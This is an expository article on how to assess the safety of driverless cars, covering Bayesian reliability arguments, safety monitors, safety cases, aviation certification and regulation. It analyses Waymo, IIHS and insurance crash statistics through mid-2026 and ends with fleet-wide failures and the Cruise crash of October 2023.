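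Driving the smaller figure, 69 million miles, without a death adds little to the assessor's confidence. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of doing so, and a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 47% chance. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds that the car meets the goal by only 2.1, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. This raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so nearly all of it came from knowledge of the design. An assessor who was 95% confident from the start would need no road test to reach the same level.

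A clean record of any length cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is better than that. The method also requires many more miles if someone dies. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵, since even the best car can have a tyre burst. After one death, the least favourable prior puts a good car's rate at that floor, where a death is extremely unlikely, so the death counts as evidence that the car is bad. The formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim, compared with 435 million by RAND's method.

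### Sources of prior confidence in learned software

An assessor needs strong evidence to be 90% confident that a system meets a goal of one death in 9 billion miles. One source is the history of similar projects. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking what fraction of comparable systems, checked in a comparable way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Few industries have kept such figures, and driverless cars have hardly existed long enough to supply any.

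The main approach in the same paper is to use a safety monitor, a separate and much simpler program that watches the learned driving software and can override it, for instance by braking when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle that the car is approaching too fast. Engineers can write the monitor by hand and check it with the methods they use for conventional software.

Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* why simplicity can help so much. Engineers cannot multiply two programs' failure rates to get the failure rate of the pair, because the same hard inputs may make both fail. But a monitor simple enough to verify may contain no faults, in which case it handles hard inputs as well as easy ones. Engineers may therefore multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains a fault. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours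 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the pair fails at most once in 10 million hours.

This works best where the danger is simple. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, think a nearly faultless monitor is plausible for a heavy truck in an open mine. They do not expect one for a car on public roads, where hazards can be subtle and braking is sometimes the wrong response. The car also has to deliver passengers in reasonable time, which limits how often the monitor can intervene. The monitor's success depends on which mistakes the driving software makes, so retraining the software can change how well the monitor protects the car, even if the monitor stays the same.

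Monitors are also hard to test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To judge whether the decision was right, analysts must model what would have happened if the monitor had let the car drive on, and that model may be wrong.

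Simulation can produce far more miles than any fleet. By August 2020 Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had simulated more than 10 billion. But an assessor with no initial opinion would need about 21 billion simulated miles without a death to be 90% confident that the goal in the worked example had been met, and the simulator would have to reproduce road hazards realistically and at their real frequency. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that testers still lack a sound statistical basis for deciding when to stop, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

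Mathematical proof is another candidate, but it requires an exact statement of what the program should do. Engineers can write one for a routine that keeps a minimum braking distance, but nobody has written one for recognising a pedestrian. Proofs about driving software therefore cover only parts of it, and engineers rely largely on testing for perception. A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing if the requirements are mistaken, which Rushby considers the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems.

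Zhao and colleagues found that models extrapolating from past improvement were useful for planning tests, but reject them as evidence of safety. They fitted standard software reliability models to 528 occasions, over 51 months, on which Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver. A falling rate of handovers does not mean that every update helped, and if the latest one made the car much worse, the model's estimate would not reflect this until the next failure.

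### Wishful priors

The obvious objection is that a company with money at stake will overrate its own design. Suppose the evidence justified a prior confidence of 50%, but the company claimed 90%. After 69 million clean miles, it would report 95% confidence when the evidence justified only 68%. The conservative method does not protect against this error, because it takes the prior confidence, θ, as given.

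Past systems give reason for suspicion. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early software of the Space Shuttle, an expensive and carefully checked system, had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Zhao and colleagues reply that their method removes a different source of optimism, the extra assumptions that analysts slip in when they choose a convenient distribution. The company must state its confidence as a single number, which others can dispute. If the number is low, the method requires more driving than RAND's. They concede, however, that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem".

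British nuclear regulators faced the same problem at the Sizewell B power station in the early 1990s. The designers needed the reactor's protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could back up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it. Scepticism about the prior therefore led to a more modest claim and more reliance on the hardware, which people understood better.

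In December 2025 Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of most of this work, defended the approach on a mailing list for safety engineers. Another member, Derek Jones, had called RAND's calculation silly because it assumed only 100 cars. Jones calculated that a fleet of 100,000, driving an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that a fleet of that size is already in mass operation, which the test miles were supposed to justify. He added that strong claims remain hard to prove even after the later refinements of the method, and that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have before it.

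### New cities, new software and growing fleets

Some of those refinements apply when the car or its environment changes. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city, and the operator is 99% confident that it will be no more dangerous in a second city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that the car needs another 19 million clean miles in the second city before the assessor can make the same claim there. If the operator is only 80% confident, the car needs about 170 million, more than twice the distance it needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

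This happens even though the assessor has more evidence than before, because the 90% confidence in the design applied only to the first city. All that carries over is 80% confidence that the car is no worse in the second. In the least favourable case, the remaining 20% of the probability falls on cars that are superb in the first city and slightly worse than human drivers in the second. More driving in the first city cannot rule those cars out, and past a certain point it makes them more probable, because they are the cars most likely to produce an extraordinarily long clean record there.

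*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows a similar limit. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios under new conditions give 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises it only to 90%, and where it levels off depends largely on the prior beliefs. A developer who wants to transfer a record therefore gains more from explaining why the new conditions are no harder than from driving further in the old ones.

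Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor include doubts about whether miles are independent in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad find that when the assessor has such doubts, confidence first rises as clean results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions could give even an unreliable system a perfect run. They also show that a log that doesn't distinguish types of failure, such as false alarms and missed hazards, can make a deliberately cautious calculation dangerously optimistic. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to describing the whole car by a single failure rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) instead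 calculates the chance of a fatal accident from the hazards of each operating condition and the imperfections of the car's perception and monitors.

The most practical refinement replaces the distant goal with a nearer one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask how long a fleet can go on operating before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable. If an assessor is 92% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, a clean period of any length supports 95% confidence in no accident over the next five times as much operation. For a growing fleet this lasts less long on the calendar. When a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so the safe period h after t years satisfies

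(t + h)² = 6t²,

which gives h = 1.45t. One clean year supports about a year and a half more, during which the operator can collect further evidence. The scheme suits a mine or factory, where the vehicles and their surroundings rarely change. On public roads it covers only the early days of a fleet, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident, and a single one destroys all the confidence that this version of the method can provide.

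### How regulators certify airliners

Aviation regulators approve new airliners against the billion-hour target, which no test flight could demonstrate. For hardware, engineers list the ways each function could fail and what would follow. They also start from the parts and work out, for example, how a stuck valve would affect the pressure beyond it and whether the crew would know. The worse the consequence, the rarer the failure has to be. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, designers add spare units. These help much less if they fail together, so analysts search for common-cause failures, in which one fault or event, such as a fire or contaminated fuel, disables many units at once.

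Engineers who understand how an aircraft works can predict what it will do in combinations of failures it has never experienced. They base these predictions on the measured behaviour of its parts and on how those parts connect.

Software certification relies more on prescribed working practices, which stand in for a numerical target. Western regulators currently take these practices from a document called DO-178C. Rushby counted 57 objectives in its predecessor, DO-178B, for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be catastrophic. The corresponding failure rates are about one in 100,000 hours, one in 10 million and one in a billion. Rushby asks how eight more objectives could make a program a hundred times more reliable, and how one more could make it a hundred times more reliable again. The last objective requires tests showing that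 each condition in a decision affects the outcome, but such tests do not measure reliability.

Rushby's answer is that the practices make the program more likely to have no faults, which raises the prior confidence. They do so partly through understanding, because programmers can trace every line of code to a requirement and explain why it is there. A driverless car's developer can copy the record-keeping, independent review and control of changes, but cannot trace a neural network in this way because its individual weights do not correspond to requirements. The same practices therefore justify less confidence.

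Service history provides the final check. Airlines introduce a new type gradually, report incidents and make the repairs that regulators order. These precautions matter because certified claims are sometimes wrong, even in an exceptionally disciplined industry. The Boeing 737 MAX had passed certification before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In each crash, an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had misunderstood how pilots would react, and its analysis assumed that they would correct the problem within seconds.

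Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate what such errors imply for a new aircraft. If the certified claim has probability P of being true, the risk on the next flight is at most

P × q_L + (1 − P) × q_H,

where q_L is the claimed failure probability and q_H the worst that the assessor thinks possible if the claim is wrong. With 99% confidence in a claim of one in a billion, and one in 1,000 as the worst case, the sum is about one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Making the claim ten times stricter would change nothing, while halving the doubt would halve the risk.

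It also helps to have a second argument that limits how dangerous the system could be if the main safety claim is false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini imagines that 10% of new airliner models prove far worse than certified, with one accident in 100 flights, which puts the risk of an accident on an early flight at about one in 1,000. Suppose the designers could also show that, even if their main claim were false, the rate would not exceed one in 10,000. The risk would then fall to about one in 100,000. Understanding what happens if the main claim is false can therefore protect early passengers more than additional evidence that it is true.

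The FAA can see in retrospect that most large airliner types have had low accident rates. The hard question at certification, as Strigini put it in December 2025, is whether a new type will also have a low rate or be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers find the defect.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. A claim that a car can operate at night in one city might rest on claims about its sensors, its response to pedestrians and its behaviour when a computer fails. The evidence could include test results, simulations, proofs and the record of earlier versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as a way to combine testing with prior confidence.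 The format lets a critic challenge a particular step, but it does not ensure that each step is sound.

Waymo judges whether a release is ready by the methods in its safety case, and uses crash data afterwards as "retrospective validation of our performance on the road". Its 2023 account of the approach sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, and covers hazards from the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The safety case comes first because a new version has no road record on the day of its release, and rare failures take many miles to measure. In Bayesian terms, the safety case provides a prior that is then updated with road data. Outsiders can examine Waymo's crashes and miles in detail, but they have only an outline of the safety case, so they cannot easily judge how much prior confidence it deserves.

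Several standards guide such arguments. Salako and Muhammad list ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faulty electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that is not broken but not good enough, as when a camera is dazzled. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out how to examine a whole safety case and calls for developers to update the case as operating experience comes in.

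Regulators are moving towards safety cases at different speeds. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before sale. In January 2025 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a participant's safety case. In April 2025 California, which issues its own permits, proposed requiring applicants to submit a safety case.

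Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires government authorisation and holds automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government began consulting on the principles that will spell out what that standard means, and its code of practice for road trials already calls for a safety case. In January 2026 a working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules for much of the world, approved a draft global regulation. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after deployment. It has two versions because some countries have an authority approve vehicles before sale, so that an official has to decide whether the manufacturer's prior confidence is justified, while others let manufacturers certify their own vehicles and initially make that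 judgment themselves.

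## The crash record of driverless cars

A developer writes its safety case before its cars carry passengers. Once they do, outsiders can compare the developer's claims with a statistical record. Waymo has by far the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

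### How Waymo makes the comparison

The 82% comes from counts of crashes and miles for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo counts only miles without a human driver, whether or not a passenger is on board. Its crash count comes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA under a 2021 rule, the Standing General Order. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone is hurt, including a pedestrian or someone in another car, regardless of fault. Waymo leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police statistics do not count such vehicles either.

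The human benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where taxis do much of their driving, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. In a hypothetical example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and the driverless cars do three quarters of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If most human driving in the county is suburban, the county average might be only 3.

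The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and may not fit each city, but even without the correction, the 82% reduction would fall only to about 74%. Waymo does not make this adjustment to the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

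The analysts also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which is the rate at which a given vehicle crashes. Comparing a fleet's crashed cars with the rate of 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

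### The results through June 2026

The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
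| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes and Waymo had about 183, which is 841 fewer. Waymo's own rate is similar in all five areas, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the differences between cities in the last column come mostly from the benchmark. The San Francisco figure in particular depends on measuring that benchmark correctly.

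The largest part of the reduction comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The cars do least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer. These two figures are enough to recover the counts. If 55 is about 94.8% of the expected number, that number is 58, and the cars had 3. With so few events, the assessor needs to know how far chance could have lowered the count. When a fleet should have m such crashes on average, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k as

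e^(−m) mᵏ / k!.

The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the value of m at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025,

which gives m = 8.77. The lower end, at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance, is 0.62. Dividing both by 58 gives a true reduction of between 85% and 99%, so luck cannot account for the result.

The count of three could still rise, because Waymo puts a crash in this class only when a police report confirms the severity, and lists it as "unknown" until it has the report. Three more such crashes would lower the estimated reduction to 90%. Waymo announced these results on 24 September 2026, and they were still its latest in early December.

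### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. Waymo had raised the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. The IIHS instead removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported.

The researchers began with 977 incidents that operators of driverless cars had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded about a quarter because the incidents happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for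 159. Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and were involved in 64 of these incidents.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper, or 4% according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin result is based on two crashes in 0.56 million miles. By the exact method, that is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, which is too wide a range to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers there.

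Much of the gap between 68% and Waymo's 82% arises because the IIHS total includes crashes that damaged only the vehicles. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81%. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two analyses cover different periods and their methods differ in several other ways.

The largest difference is in San Francisco. IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city. The IIHS human rate there was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because the streets where Waymo drives are more dangerous. If so, the 35% figure understates how well the cars did, but the 90% figure depends on the weighting being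 right.

### Insurance claims

Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both use crash reports that Waymo wrote. Insurance claims come from other people, who have a financial reason to report what happened. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo therefore studied third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the insured car demands payment for damage or an injury.

Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to the ZIP codes where Waymo drove. Human drivers would have produced about 78 property claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, which is 88%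 and 92% fewer.

Some of Waymo's advantage over the average car might have come from running a modern fleet. The researchers also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

With only two injury claims, the exact interval for the reduction is wide, from 72% to 99%. The study mainly covers harm for which the driverless car was responsible, rather than all crashes, because a driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo will not usually collect from Waymo's insurer. Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees co-wrote the study, but the claims are a useful check on whether the company's own reports omit or understate injuries.

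### Deaths

RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and without any change to the car, to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars have gone nearly that far, at 271.3 million miles, but they have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, and Waymo has changed their software repeatedly.

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described the collision as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. It happened at Sixth and Harrison streets, according to *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings & Hastings.

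The second crash was in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then struck the rider and drove away. The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), police said another car had knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

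On these accounts, other drivers set off all three crashes. But comparing a Waymo count of zero with the ordinary human rate would be wrong, because that rate includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a light. An analyst who excludes crashes in which the driver was blameless has to exclude them for both Waymo and human drivers.

Counting all involvement is easier. The IIHS tables list 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure of 1.09, which counts each death once however many vehicles were in the crash, and includes freeways, where driving is safer per mile. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash falls outside the areas and dates of Waymo's data, which leaves two. If six were the true average, the chance of two or fewer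 would be

e^(−6) (1 + 6 + 18) = 6.2%.

The best estimate is that the cars are in fatal crashes a third as often as human drivers, but the exact 95% interval runs from 4% to about 120% of the human rate, so an assessor cannot quite rule out that the two rates are equal. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

A single crash can still change the result. With two fatal crashes, the cars would need about 286 million miles to pass the test, which they would have reached in late July 2026 at roughly 4 million miles a week. The Dallas crash in early August raises the requirement to about 352 million. The cars would therefore have passed if an assessor had stopped counting on July 31, but not if the assessor had waited two more weeks.

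The record for serious injuries does not settle the matter either, because the share of serious crashes that are fatal may differ between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's percentages for each city imply that two of its three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe match these locations and meet the definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of the three. The benchmarks suggest that only about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to establish that Waymo's share is different, but there is a plausible reason to expect it to be, because a car that seldom causes a crash will still be hit by reckless drivers, and some of those collisions are very violent.

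Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes. The study does not measure new kinds of mistake that the software might make, because it started from crashes that people had caused.

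### Can a company's own data be trusted?

Waymo files the crash reports and supplies the mileage, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But the law requires it to report every known crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and the people in the other vehicle can go to the police, an insurer or the press. NHTSA also took action against Cruise, then owned by General Motors, after finding that it had not fully reported a 2023 crash that injured a pedestrian.

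Waymo publishes the identifying number of every crash it counts, so that others can repeat the analysis. It also disclosed that in September 2025 it excluded Atlanta and Mountain View because its cars had driven too little there (Waymo, 2025). The cars had no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, neither of which hurt anyone, so the exclusion did not make the results look better.

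No one outside Waymo has audited the mileage in the same way. But overstating the miles by 10% would barely change the result, and Waymo would have to overstate them more than fivefold to make an injury rate equal to that of human drivers look 82% lower.

The written descriptions are a weaker part of the record. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify crashes from the operators' accounts and compared its answers with the coded entries in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe events. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the airbag.

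This affects the IIHS study more than Waymo's, because the IIHS researchers used the descriptions to judge whether someone would have called the police. They partly guarded against this by counting every crash whose coded entries showed an airbag deployment. The same problem calls for some caution about judgments of fault, such as those in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, which examined 45 crashes from 2025. Three of these happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path. Waymo's comparison avoids the problem by counting crashes regardless of fault.

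Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had no occupants, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Across all operators, Jang found a reported injury in 28% of severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

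Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed were 82% less frequent than the benchmark, and crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed were 95% less frequent. The empty seats lower the injury figures somewhat, but they cannot explain the lower rate of airbag deployments.

### Which human drivers?

The usual benchmark of human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A critic may reasonably ask whether a driverless car should have to beat a sober, attentive driver instead. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe.

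Waymo replies that the general benchmark shows how road safety changes when its cars replace existing driving. The company uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated tests, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, and the same person may be attentive on one street and distracted on the next.

As a rough calculation, suppose that attentive, sober drivers have half the average crash rate. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would then be 64% instead of 82%, and the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to 29, still far above the actual three. The IIHS reduction for all reportable crashes would drop from 68% to about 37%. Two fatal crashes against an expected three would be no evidence of an advantage.

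Professional drivers are another possible standard. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in San Francisco. The study of human drivers behind that comparison estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, which is 27 times the IIHS rate for police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area. Most of the difference probably comes from including minor contacts that nobody would report. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), also objected that the researchers had combined two data sets on generous assumptions, and had chosen a citywide rate higher than the one they had high confidence in, which covered only a small part of the city. If the benchmark is too high, the comparison makes the driverless cars look safer than they are.

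### Roads, weather and new software

The record comes from city streets in places with little snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also excludes freeways and snowy places from the human benchmark, so their absence does not bias the comparison within the operating domain. But the 82% figure does not necessarily apply to freeways or snowy cities. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without human drivers in Denver, where it snows every winter.

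Even within the five areas, the match is incomplete. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crashes are more common, an adjusted benchmark would probably show a higher crash rate for human drivers. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and crashes on slower roads tend to cause milder injuries. Nobody can say which effect is larger without mileage for each kind of road and hour.

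Waymo's totals also combine every version of its software. The company says that each version has too few crashes to analyze separately, and that safety researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' versions of a feature such as automatic braking.

The successive totals provide a partial check. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes in March, and Waymo gave the same figure in June and September. Old miles dilute any recent change in these cumulative figures, so a better test uses the recent miles alone. Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes in 170.7 million miles through December 2025, which implies about 663 expected and 119 observed. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals leaves about 361 expected and 64 observed in the 100 million miles added since, again an 82% reduction. The average injury rate did not get noticeably worse during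 six months of new software and rapid growth.

The same check would miss a release that raised only the risk of fatal crashes. If the whole fleet ran one release for a month, it would drive about 17 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes at the usual rate. A release that doubled that rate would have about 23, and the company would probably notice. But a release with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 69% chance of having none that month.

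### Other operators

Operators must report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report miles, and only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for a comparison with human drivers. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving all the remaining companies. Cruise's cars had no driver in 41 of its 50 crashes. Cruise's driverless crash rate would be about twice that of human drivers if those 41 crashes happened over 5 million miles, but about half if they happened over 20 million.

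Jang compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. An ordinary rear-end collision has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles among human drivers is 1. Among driverless cars in the more severe rear-end collisions, the ratio was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo, it was 0.14, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

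So other companies' cars also seem to be hit from behind much more often than they hit someone else. This ratio doesn't show how often the cars crash, because doubling every kind of crash would leave it unchanged. Hard braking could also lower the ratio of crashes in which the car hits someone to those in which it is hit, by causing more drivers to run into it, although Jang found no sign of this in the data. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require each operator to report its miles by month and place, and whether a person was supervising the car. Until that happens, Waymo's crash record can't be assumed to apply to other companies.

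## Recalls and fleet-wide failures that an average conceals

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck in the road one day in 1,000. If the causes are independent, such as a flat tyre in one street and a badly parked van in another, about one car gets stuck each day, and six or more get stuck on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If the cars all share a single cause, the average is the same, but all 1,000 get stuck together, once every 1,000 days on average. One recovery truck that takes an hour per car can handle one car a day. Fifty such trucks would need 20 hours to clear 1,000 cars, and ambulances would have to get round the remaining cars in the meantime.

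Real fleets fall between these extremes. If N cars each get stuck with probability p on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the number stuck has an average of Np and a standard deviation of

√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

For the fleet of 1,000, the average is 1 whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is 0.1 and about 32 when ρ is 1. If the fleet is ten times as large and the causes are independent, the standard deviation rises only about threefold, so a bad day affects a smaller share of the cars. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation rises tenfold, so that share stays the same.

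Driverless cars are exposed to common-cause failures because they all run the same program. In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software in both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Human drivers also crash together, in fog or on black ice, but one driver's misjudgment does not make the next driver's nearly certain.

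Larger fleets are more exposed to fleet-wide failures. They have more cars near any one event, they encounter rare situations sooner, and their cars compete for the same street space and staff.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

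Engineers found the cause in the car's recorded data. According to the recall report Cruise filed the next month, the software had classified the impact as a side collision, and the car was supposed to move out of traffic after one. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the data for an inquiry Cruise had commissioned, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software neither classified them as part of a person nor tracked them.

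Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, and its own rather generous comparison with human drivers had favoured its cars. According to an estimate in the recall report, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash is between 61% and 95%, so Cruise could have learned almost nothing about this fault from its average. A fleet with the same fault driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in mid-2026, would have such a crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

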